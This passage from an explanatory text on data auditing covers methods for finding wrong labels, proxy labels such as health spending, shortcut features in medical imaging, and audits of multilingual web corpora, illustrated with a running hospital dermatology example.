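The counts also give an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Of the six photographs labelled benign, the method counted four as benign and one as malignant. Scaling those five up to six gives 4.8 and 1.2. The malignant row needs no scaling, because its counts of one benign and three malignant add up to four. The estimated share of wrong labels is therefore (1.2 + 1) / 10 = 22%. The estimated error rate also differs by true class. An estimated 1.2 of 4.2 malignant lesions are labelled benign (29%), while 1 of 5.8 benign lesions is labelled malignant (17%). The team can have people check the suspect examples, or delete them and give the remaining examples of each class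 more weight to compensate.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that the counting finds all the wrong labels and no others if three conditions hold. The chance of each wrong label must depend only on the example's true class. Each label must go to members of its own class at a higher rate than to members of any other. Any errors in the model's probabilities must be too small to move them across a threshold.

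The first condition often fails in medicine, where doctors mislabel hard cases more than easy ones. The last condition can fail because the model used to find errors learns from the same labels. If all three clinics record a rare cancer as eczema, the model learns to predict eczema and the method flags none of these errors. In an audit of a collection of 400,000 scanned documents, confident learning missed most of the errors.

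The counts can also show that a list of classes is badly designed. ImageNet has separate classes for "missile" and "projectile", although missiles are projectiles. The method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet are labelled "projectile", which is hardly a mistake by the labellers.

### Ten well-known test sets

The best-known measurement of label errors comes from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used confident learning to flag examples that were probably mislabeled in ten public datasets that researchers use to compare models. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets, and saw both the given label and the one the method suggested. An example counted as a confirmed error if fewer than three of the five workers supported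 the given label.

| Dataset | Contents | Suspects confirmed | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 20% | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 88% | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 90% | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 19% | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 73% | 3.90% |
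| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 54% | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 26% | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 75% | 10.12% |

The average label error rate is 3.3%. About half of the labels flagged as suspect were wrong, so deleting every flagged label without a human check would have removed many correct ones.

These rates are minimums, because nobody checked the examples the method had not flagged. For ImageNet, the researchers therefore had experts examine about 1,900 images, one flagged and one unflagged from each class where possible. The experts spent 67 seconds per image, compared with five for the online workers, and found problems with 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since nearly nine in ten images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true rate for ImageNet was closer to 20%.

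That 20% includes pictures in which both the given and the suggested object appear. When the experts' findings are weighted by the share of images flagged, these pictures make up about half of the 20%. Only about 5% of ImageNet's images clearly belonged to the suggested class instead of the given one, and the rest of the 20% matched neither label.

Removing the confirmed errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 models. But on the images with a clearly wrong label, the ranking nearly reversed once the labels were corrected. NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. If wrong labels made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 overall. Large networks may do worse on the corrected labels because they learn the labellers' habitual mistakes. The choice of images may also have affected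 the ranking, since a ResNet-50 flagged the suspected errors and suggested the corrections, and that network rose from 20th place to second.

### Reading wrong labels off a finished model

Confident learning needs extra models because a network that trains for long enough also fits its wrong labels. It then predicts them confidently, so they look correct. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) showed that the trained network still holds a trace of the wrong labels.

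The trace is in the gradients. An example's gradient is the list of changes to the network's weights that would make it fit that example's label better. Its size is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the label, so it shrinks towards zero as the network learns the label. Dividing the absolute values in the list by their total cancels the factor 1 − p. The remaining pattern shows where in the network the example asks for change. For a cat labelled "dog", it resembles neither the pattern of the other dogs nor that of the cats. The test then works as follows:

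1. Compute each example's pattern under its given label, and average the patterns for each class.
2. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the example's pattern.
3. Pretend that the example has that class's label and compute its pattern again.
4. Flag the example if the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fitted the old class.

In one trial on small photographs, 39.4% of the human labels were wrong. After 40 passes through the data, the network's predictions differed from only 0.6% of the labels. The new test flagged 28.9% of the labels, and 97% of those it flagged were wrong.

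Li and colleagues compared this with confident learning in 11 settings with noisy labels. Confident learning came closer to the true amount of noise, finding 93% of it on average, while the new test found 74%. The new test's flags were correct more often (94% against 85%), and it took 14 seconds, while confident learning took 23 minutes to train four more models. Removing the flagged examples and retraining gave about the same accuracy with either method.

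They also report that confident learning flagged 4.6% of CIFAR-100's original labels, while their own test flagged 1.0%. They treated all of those labels as correct, which is probably unfair to confident learning because some of the labels it flagged may be wrong. Online workers had already confirmed errors in 5.85% of the dataset's test labels.

The test does worst on plausible mistakes. In a set of photographs with 100 classes, it caught 54% of the labels that named an unrelated class but only 28% of those that named a closely related one. It also did much worse on text than on images.

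A side finding may be the most useful result for an audit before training. After only two passes through the data, the network hadn't yet fitted the wrong labels, and counting how often it disagreed with the labels gave an estimated error rate of 39.5%, almost exactly the true rate. With 100 classes, the same count gave 8.8% on the supposedly clean labels, so the method works less well when there are many classes. The gradient test is more useful to someone who receives a finished model along with its training data. It is also useful for hospitals, because the owner of the photographs can compute a few numbers for each one and send only those to an auditor.

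### Ranking suspects so that people review fewer

People still have to decide whether a suspect label is wrong, and their time is the main expense. SelfClean, a method first built for images, ranks a whole dataset from most to least suspect, so reviewers can start at the top and stop when they run out of money. It scores a label by comparing how close the example's embedding is to embeddings with the same label and to embeddings with other labels.

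Gonzalez-Jimenez, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Data Quality Audits for Audio*, adapted it to sound. They changed about 5% of the labels in a collection of 2,000 recordings to other classes at random, then measured how many recordings a reviewer would have to hear to find them. The ranked list saved an average of 94.6% of the effort compared with listening in random order. If the hospital group had 500 wrong labels and wanted to find 400 of them, it would have to check about 8,000 photographs in random order. With the same saving, it would check about 430.

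Real errors are harder to find than random ones. Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues also tested both methods on a music collection with known labelling mistakes, using average precision, a score that reaches 1 when every error is ranked ahead of every correct label. SelfClean scored 0.18 and confident learning 0.21, though both had scored around 0.9 on the random errors. On recordings of industrial pumps, SelfClean scored 0.75 and confident learning 0.48. Neither method is reliably better, and a saving measured on randomly changed labels is a poor guide to the saving on real mistakes.

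### Agreement among strong models

Auditors can now also ask several capable models to answer every question and flag those where all the models contradict the given label. This has mostly been tested on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?*, by Gema, Leang and colleagues, reports that reviewers checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed.

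EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December 2026 study of 5,406 MMLU questions by Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They put the questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Earlier reviewers had found 34 of these errors, and the other 29 were new.

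So when the models unanimously disagreed with a key, the key was nearly always wrong. But of the 85 keys that the earlier reviewers had corrected among these questions, the models unanimously disagreed with only 34. An auditor who relied on unanimity would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

Smaller or less united panels raise more false alarms. Among the medical questions that no model got right, there were 94 where at least eight of the 12 models agreed on an answer other than the key. The AI auditor judged the question or key to be faulty in 59 of these. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three disputed items by hand. One had independent evidence that its label was wrong, one was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option more than once.

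Models often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both answered a question about an image incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with the 26% to 27% expected if their errors were unrelated. Using models from different companies doesn't remove this problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), one OpenAI model and three Anthropic models all got the same six of 46 hard science questions wrong.

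Sometimes the answers differ only in form. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry problem for which four models gave an energy per mole while the key gave the same quantity per gram. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* treats such grading faults as a separate category from wrong keys and ambiguous questions.

An auditor could also use a panel of models on the hospital group's photographs. But if the models had all learned mostly from photographs of lighter skin, they could agree on a wrong diagnosis for a lesion on darker skin and lead the auditor to doubt a correct label.

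### The argument that large models tolerate wrong labels

Checking labels may be unnecessary if training averages the errors away. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found evidence for this in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They added 100 randomly labelled copies for every correctly labelled image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a network trained on the mixture still read over 90% of new digits correctly. With ten random labels for each correct one, a network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

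With enough data, a network can learn to recognize digits even when there are 100 random labels for each clean one, because the correct label is still slightly more common than any other. Out of 101 labels, an image of a 7 gets the label "7" about 11 times on average, once from the clean label and ten times by chance, and each of the other nine digits about ten times. The wrong labels are spread evenly over nine digits, so their effects on the network roughly cancel out, while the correct labels reinforce one another. Larger networks tolerated the noise better than small ones.

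Rolnick and colleagues name several conditions. There must be enough clean labels. Reaching 90% accuracy on the digits took 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one (22,000 examples in all), and 10,000 when there were 50 (510,000 in all). The noise must not be adversarial, and the correct label must remain the most likely one for each class, if only by a small margin. As long as it did, it made little difference whether the wrong labels were spread evenly or concentrated on easily confused classes.

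Their design also differs from what most teams face, because they added wrong labels to a fixed set of correct ones. In a dataset of fixed size, each wrong label replaces a correct one, and they found that losing correct examples does more damage than adding wrong ones.

### Why systematic errors do not cancel

The counting argument fails when the wrong label is the most common one. If the clinics record most early melanomas of one type as moles, "mole" is the most likely label for those lesions, and training on more photographs from the same clinics reinforces the error. The overall error rate may still be tiny because these lesions are rare.

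Text has a similar problem, because one mistake can spread through many copies. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five language models on 59 questions whose answers differ between the original and corrected versions of official documents. The models answered from memory. Most answers matched neither version, but of the 127 that matched one, 45% matched the mistake. On three questions all five models gave the mistaken version, so a check based on agreement between models would have missed the error.

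Errors that agree with each other can do more harm even when the right label is still the commonest. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. It had 2,818 training examples, which a language model had written and labelled, and it scored 86.9% on new ones. They then replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones:

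| Wrong labels | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, random | −0.2 points |
| 20%, random | −3.4 points |
| 40%, random | −8.7 points |
| 20%, each moved to the option most easily confused with the right one | −7.4 points |

At the same rate, consistent errors do about twice as much damage as random ones. The experiment is small, with synthetic data and one training run per row of the table. Khan and Misri also note that they used the test examples to decide which options are easily confused, which may exaggerate the gap. Still, the experiment is closer to the hospital group's situation than the digit experiment is. With about a hundred examples per option, 20 examples with the same wrong label look like a real pattern to the model.

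The same experiment suggests that finding label errors is worthwhile. Training on a random 75% of the clean examples scored 87.0%, no worse than training on all of them. The 20% of examples with wrong labels were therefore not needed, and keeping them lowered accuracy. Whether to relabel such examples or collect others depends partly on price.

This account can explain both why larger networks tolerate random noise and why NASNet does poorly on ImageNet's corrected labels. A network with more capacity is better at picking out faint patterns, whether they come from correct labels or from labellers' habitual mistakes.

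This tolerance does not extend to the test set, where label errors of any kind distort the score. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 4% of lesions and, independently, 5% of the test labels are wrong. With two classes, the measured error is 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 8.6%, more than double the true 4%. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller recommend using the better labels for the test set if the budget doesn't cover both the training and test sets. The hospital group could start with the malignant and disputed cases among its 2,000 test photographs, and compare the recorded diagnosis with the laboratory's report wherever a tissue sample exists.

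## Labels and features that stand for the wrong thing

A model can learn the wrong thing even from a dataset that mirrors its target population and has labels every annotator agrees on. One cause is a proxy label, which records something easy to measure instead of what the model is meant to predict. Suppose the hospital group had labelled each photograph with whether the clinic sent the patient to a specialist. Two clerks would never disagree, because the appointment records show this exactly. But the group wants to know which patients need a specialist, and a model trained on past referrals would reproduce the clinics' habits, including any tendency to refer some kinds of patient too late.

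The other cause is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in this dataset but has nothing to do with the task. If one clinic sees most of the cancers and photographs each lesion beside a ruler, a model can score well by detecting rulers. Identification codes on scanned pages can reveal a document's class in the same way.

### Health spending as a label for health need

Many American health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so the systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, these tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to the inputs, predictions and training label of one widely used tool, which outsiders seldom get.

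The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. They included each patient's risk scores from the algorithm, insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

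Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse results on tests of blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. The difference in long-term blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict its label, the patient's total medical spending in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have medical spending of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared only predictions with labels would have found almost nothing wrong.

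The label caused the gap because, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than white patients' care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and that trust and doctors' attitudes also matter. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors.

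"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" simulates a different selection to show who was losing places in the care program. The simulation swapped white patients just above the risk-score cutoff with Black patients just below it wherever the Black patient had more chronic illnesses, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

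No algorithm could achieve that in practice, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, and an algorithm has to predict them. A second experiment is more realistic. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses |
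|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The last three columns show how much of each outcome the top 3% accounted for. Replacing total costs with illnesses nearly doubled the share of Black patients in this group. The group still accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs, which the programme is best placed to reduce.

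Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted that the study did not name the product. Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, identified the company behind it and reported its reply that the conclusions were "misleading", because health systems use many data elements besides cost to select patients. In the study, Black patients made up 19.2% of those the hospital actually enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those among them with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. So the doctors' extra information corrected little of the gap, at least at this hospital.

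Spending was still a defensible label. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted costs. No single measure of health could replace spending. The choice of label depends on what the programme is for, which is another reason to begin an audit with a statement of use.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers changed only the label, to an index of predicted health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

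### Comparing a label with independent measures

Most of the study examined a finished algorithm, but the $1,801 figure needs no model. An auditor can get such a figure before training in three steps:

1. Find a measure of the real target that does not come from the same process as the label, such as blood tests for health need.
2. Group people who are equal on that measure, and compare their average labels between subgroups.
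3. Reverse the comparison by grouping people with equal labels and comparing the independent measure.

Both comparisons are worth doing because the third step can mislead on its own. If one subgroup is sicker on average and the label is a noisy but fair measure of illness, members of that subgroup will tend to be sicker than others with the same label. Noise cannot explain the result of the second step in the spending study, though. If anything, a noisy count of illnesses would have made Black patients' care look more expensive than that of others with the same count, but it cost less.

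To check the referral labels, the hospital group could ask a cancer registry which of its past patients had melanoma. If the clinics had referred 90% of those with lighter skin at the first visit and 70% of those with darker skin, the labels would miss 10% of the melanomas in lighter skin and 30% in darker skin. A sample of patients would be enough, since the group needs only these rates, not a new label for every photograph.

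The independent measure can have the same flaw as the label. People who seldom see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower bills, so a count of chronic illnesses probably understates the gap in need. Laboratory results are better, but they exist only for people who had the test. Obermeyer and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever a label reflects unequal treatment, for instance when recorded crime is used to measure actual crime, or a supervisor's rating is used to measure an employee's ability.

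### COVID-19 models that recognised the source of the image

In 2020, many teams trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2021) reviewed papers from January to early October 2020. Of the 2,212 papers found, 415 passed a first screening and about 60 passed a quality check. The reviewers judged that none of the models had potential clinical use, because of flaws in method, underlying biases or both.

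DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what models that detect COVID-19 in radiographs had learned. Because the disease was new and images were scarce, developers had often taken the positive images from one collection and the negative ones from another. Janizek called this "worst-case confounding" in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). Any visible difference between the two collections then predicts the label perfectly, so a model can learn to tell the collections apart without learning anything about the disease. This can happen even if every label is right, and matching the patients' ages would not have prevented it.

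Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* describes a team that built a model typical of those in dozens of papers, then varied it slightly to produce hundreds of versions. The models performed worse on X-rays from other sources. Using methods that show which parts of an image drive a prediction, the team found that the models relied on confounding features such as arrows on the image, text markers and the patient's position.

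A drop in accuracy on new data is therefore a warning sign, but a model that shows no drop may still be unsound. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a shortcut may work in new hospitals too. For instance, if hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a model that detects beds will look accurate in all of them. They conclude that developers should have to examine what a model relies on before anyone uses it on patients.

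Probably few patients were harmed. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, according to Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts*, though perhaps only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent" because doctors relied on laboratory tests. But the problem outlasted the pandemic. Lab Manager's *AI medical image analyses can be biased* reports a 2024 study in which the models that best predicted patients' demographics from medical images also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups, which suggests that they used demographic shortcuts. In July 2026, *Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* still described medical AI models as routinely performing worse on outside data, for reasons that researchers could not yet predict well.

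### G-AUDIT, a tool for finding shortcuts before training

G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, ranks the attributes of a dataset by how likely a model is to exploit them (ICT&health, *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, July 2026). *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the full method, which extends *Data AUDIT* (2023). *Data AUDIT* found nearly imperceptible artefacts in medical images and confirmed the results with hundreds of trained models.

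An attribute is dangerous if it is both informative about the label and visible in the data. G-AUDIT measures these two properties separately.

Utility is the mutual information between attribute and label, meaning how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital group's 10,000 photographs are labelled malignant, so the uncertainty about a photograph's label is 0.469 bits. Suppose also that 2,000 photographs contain a ruler, and that 575 of these and 425 of the other 8,000 are labelled malignant. Knowing whether a photograph contains a ruler reduces the average uncertainty to 0.413 bits, so the mutual information is 0.056 bits. Drenkow and colleagues adjust this figure for chance, and on their scale an attribute identical to the label scores 1.

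Detectability is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. It is measured by training a small network with cross-validation, as in confident learning, and computing the mutual information between the predicted and true values.

A network might seem to detect an attribute when it is only detecting the disease. If most ruler photographs showed cancers, a network could guess "ruler" from the look of the lesion. To avoid this, Drenkow and colleagues train separate detectors for benign and malignant images, where the disease causes what the image shows. They don't split the data this way when the measurements come before the outcome, as in predicting deaths, because splitting by outcome can create false links. Among patients who died, for example, those without wounds are more likely to have had a disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in patients generally.

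They tried the tool on ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 skin images, after leaving out those with missing attributes:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

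The three riskiest attributes describe the file, not the patient, and probably stand for the camera or the clinic. Although the team had first resized every image to the same dimensions, the network could still predict the original height.

In a dataset with equal numbers of benign and malignant images, a yes/no attribute with a utility of 0.05 would match the label about 63% of the time. Drenkow and colleagues tested how much harm such an attribute could do by adding an artificial mark to the images, matching it to the label to varying degrees, and training a model. They then tested the model on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong label. At the utility of the riskiest attributes, the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a malignant image above a benign one, fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and a misleading cue in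 real use more often disappears than reverses.

The results on other kinds of data were less clear. In 5,201 passages from health records, which the team's model checked for stigmatising language, medical specialty was more informative than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, since all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In 34,386 intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature.

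G-AUDIT can only rank attributes that somebody has recorded. ICT&health illustrates the danger with two clinics that used different cameras, where one clinic also put rulers in its pictures. Rulers are not among the attributes that Drenkow and colleagues tested on skin images. The hospital group would have to record them first, by hand or with another program. An attribute with a low score can still cause other problems. Skin colour has a utility of zero in ISIC 2019, but a model could still do badly on darker skin because it was trained on too few examples.

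### Telling a shortcut from a legitimate predictor

A high score on both measures doesn't make an attribute a shortcut, because a good medical sign would also score high on both. Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to experts in the field. Some cases are easy. Here are the hospital group's ruler photographs again, now split by clinic:

| | With ruler | Malignant | Without ruler | Malignant |
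|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 1,600 | 560 (35%) | 400 | 140 (35%) |
| Clinics B and C | 400 | 15 (3.75%) | 7,600 | 285 (3.75%) |
| All | 2,000 | 575 (29%) | 8,000 | 425 (5%) |

Overall, a photograph with a ruler is more than five times as likely to show a cancer as one without. Within each clinic the ruler makes no difference, so it only indicates which clinic took the picture. That could help in a tool for these three clinics, because patients at clinic A are more likely to have cancer. A village surgery has no rulers, so a model that had learned to rely on them would be biased towards "benign" for every patient there.

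Ink marks are harder to judge. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin next to a lesion that worries them, so the ink would predict cancer even within one clinic. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that learned this link and produced 40% more false positives on marked skin. For the hospital group, the ink is a shortcut however well it predicts cancer, because family doctors want an opinion before a specialist has examined or marked the lesion.

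The hardest cases come from the intensive-care records, where the task was to use patients' first 24 hours of data to predict which of them would die. Drenkow and colleagues call a missing temperature an obvious shortcut. It might be one if a ward's thermometers don't send readings to the database. But staff may also have had no time to take a dying patient's temperature, and then the missing reading is a real sign of danger.

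Ventilator use is harder still. Doctors put patients on ventilators because their breathing is failing, and the established severity score from which the team took its features also takes ventilation into account. Whether a model should use it depends on the job:

- A hospital that wants to forecast deaths among its current patients can reasonably use it, as long as its doctors keep ventilating the same kinds of patient.
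- A hospital that wants to catch patients whom doctors have overlooked should probably leave it out. Those patients are not on ventilators yet, so the model would rate them as safer than they are.
- A regulator comparing death rates between hospitals should be wary, because a hospital that ventilates early would seem to have sicker patients, and its death rate would look better than it should.

In general, no statistic computed from the records alone can settle this. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in a comment reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, explain that many different causal models can produce the same dataset, so choosing between them takes experiments and expert knowledge. Some features can be tested by experiment. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology*, which deals with programs that predict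 whether two proteins interact, recommends forming a hypothesis about the bias, changing the training data or the model to test it, and comparing performance before and after. The hospital group could crop the rulers out of its photographs and retrain a model that takes little compute to train. If accuracy falls at clinic A but not on photographs from family doctors, the rulers were a shortcut.

Auditors can't crop out a ventilator, as they could an object in an image, or assign ventilators to patients at random to see what a model does. The nearest substitute is to compare intensive-care units that ventilate early with units that wait. If similar proportions of ventilated patients die in both, being on a ventilator may mean much the same thing in each. If the proportions differ widely, the model is partly learning local policy on when to ventilate, and a team that plans to use it in other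 hospitals has good reason to drop the feature.

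## Auditing text collections too large to read

Developers pretrain language models on more text than anyone could read, so they can't check it all by eye, as the hospital group can check a doubtful photograph. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a set of corpora (collections of text) in many languages, draws on about 7.2 petabytes of web archives. Even the 26.5 million Slovak web pages that Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* average 438 words each. One person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly 400 working years to read them all.

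Auditors of these collections also lack two of their usual reference points. Web pages come without labels, which a language model doesn't need because it learns by predicting the next word of its training text. A general-purpose model has no defined target population, since people may ask it about anything in any language.

Developers rely instead on automatic filters. A typical series of programs extracts the text from each page, guesses its language, drops pages that look broken or repetitive, and removes near-duplicates. Many developers also remove pages that contain banned words or score badly on some measure of quality. The computation required limits even these steps. HPLT 3.0 removes near-duplicates across all its web archives for most languages, but for English, Russian and Chinese it does so only within each crawl (one round of copying the web). An auditor can count what the filters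 recorded about each page and read a random sample of what they kept. If the developers saved the rejected pages, the auditor can sample those too.

### A hundred lines per language

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, showed how much a small sample can reveal. They recruited 51 volunteers who together knew roughly 70 languages, and took about 100 random lines from each of 205 single-language parts of five public datasets. The volunteers marked each line as usable, in the wrong language or not language at all. In the three datasets that pair sentences with translations, they also marked wrong translations.

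| Dataset | Languages audited | Usable, all languages counted equally | Usable, weighted by size | Languages under half usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (translations) | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl (translations) | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix (translations) | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

In 87 of the 205 samples, less than half the text was usable, and 15 had no usable lines. Much of the supposed Hawaiian in mC4 was Twi, a language of Ghana. WikiMatrix paired an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as the UK's prime minister with a Dutch "translation" naming Mark Rutte as the prime minister of the Netherlands.

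Few people had noticed the problems in small languages because developers usually measure quality as an average over lines. In mC4, 63% of lines come from the eight largest languages, which are nearly all clean, so the average looks good even if the text in small languages is poor. Developers had also tuned and tested their tools mostly on large languages.

A sample of 100 lines has a standard error of up to five percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a ruined corpus from a good one. An English speaker could check 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, though some volunteers spent up to two hours on languages they didn't know. Those non-speakers did fairly well, agreeing with proficient speakers 79% of the time about whether a line from CCAligned was usable. The audit's figures are rough for the datasets as a whole, because Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately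 chose many of the smallest languages.

### A content farm that passed the filters

Five years later, a similar audit of the Slovak part of *FineWeb2* (2025) found a different kind of fault. *FineWeb2* applies one filtering recipe to more than a thousand languages. Nine people inspected the parts in their native languages, and its makers asked users to review the languages they care about, which Šuppa and colleagues did for Slovak. They gave an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, tools for counting and sampling pages and told it to find systematic defects, without naming any. A native speaker then labelled samples of what the agent had found, mixed with random pages, without knowing which were which.

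Three runs produced seven findings, and the speaker's labels supported six. The largest finding was a network of machine-generated pages on free web-hosting addresses. It contained 1,408,437 documents, which made up 5.32% of the corpus and about an eighth of its words. The filters let the pages through because each was in Slovak and none was a near-copy of another. Stricter settings of the same filters would still have passed 86.6% of them. The network barely existed before 2022 but supplied 38.7% of one crawl in 2023, so the corpus-wide average hides how poor the data was that year, much as mC4's average hid the poor data in some languages.

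The model behind the agent also found the farm without any tools, by reading 300 pages drawn at random, which should include about 16 of the farm's pages. The agent cost $2.21 to $2.84 a run, against $1.03 to $1.22 for the model reading a fixed sample, and the best of four ways of choosing that sample led to more confirmed findings than any agent run. For the extra cost, the agent gave an exact count and a reusable test for each defect. The seven tests together scan the corpus in 0.7 seconds, so anyone can run them on the next version.

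Rarer faults are harder to catch by reading a sample. The agent also found a network of pornographic link pages that made up 0.20% of the corpus. A random sample of 300 would have only about a 45% chance of including any of these pages.

### Whose text the filters removed

Auditors who read only the text that filters kept can't tell what the filters wrongly removed. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined both the kept and the removed text for C4, an English corpus of 365 million documents that Google researchers had made from one month's crawl of the web. One filter removed about 30 million documents by deleting every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them.

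Dodge and colleagues sorted a random 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by topic. Clusters that were largely sexual held only 31% of the pages. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. They then used a program trained on tweets to guess the dialect of each document:

| Dialect assigned | Removed by the word list | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
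| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The word list removed pages in some dialects at a much higher rate than in others, but this explains only part of the shortage of African American English. Restoring every page it removed would raise that dialect's share from 0.07% to about 0.11%. The rest must come from the web pages themselves, from earlier filters such as the one that kept only pages rated at least 99% likely to be English, or from a dialect-identification program that works less well on web pages than on tweets.

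The audit also found that patents were the largest single source of the remaining text, and that up to about a tenth of them were machine translations. For some tests of text generation, such as summarising, as many as a quarter of the correct answers were already in the corpus, which can inflate a model's score as duplicate photographs can.

### The dispute over filtering

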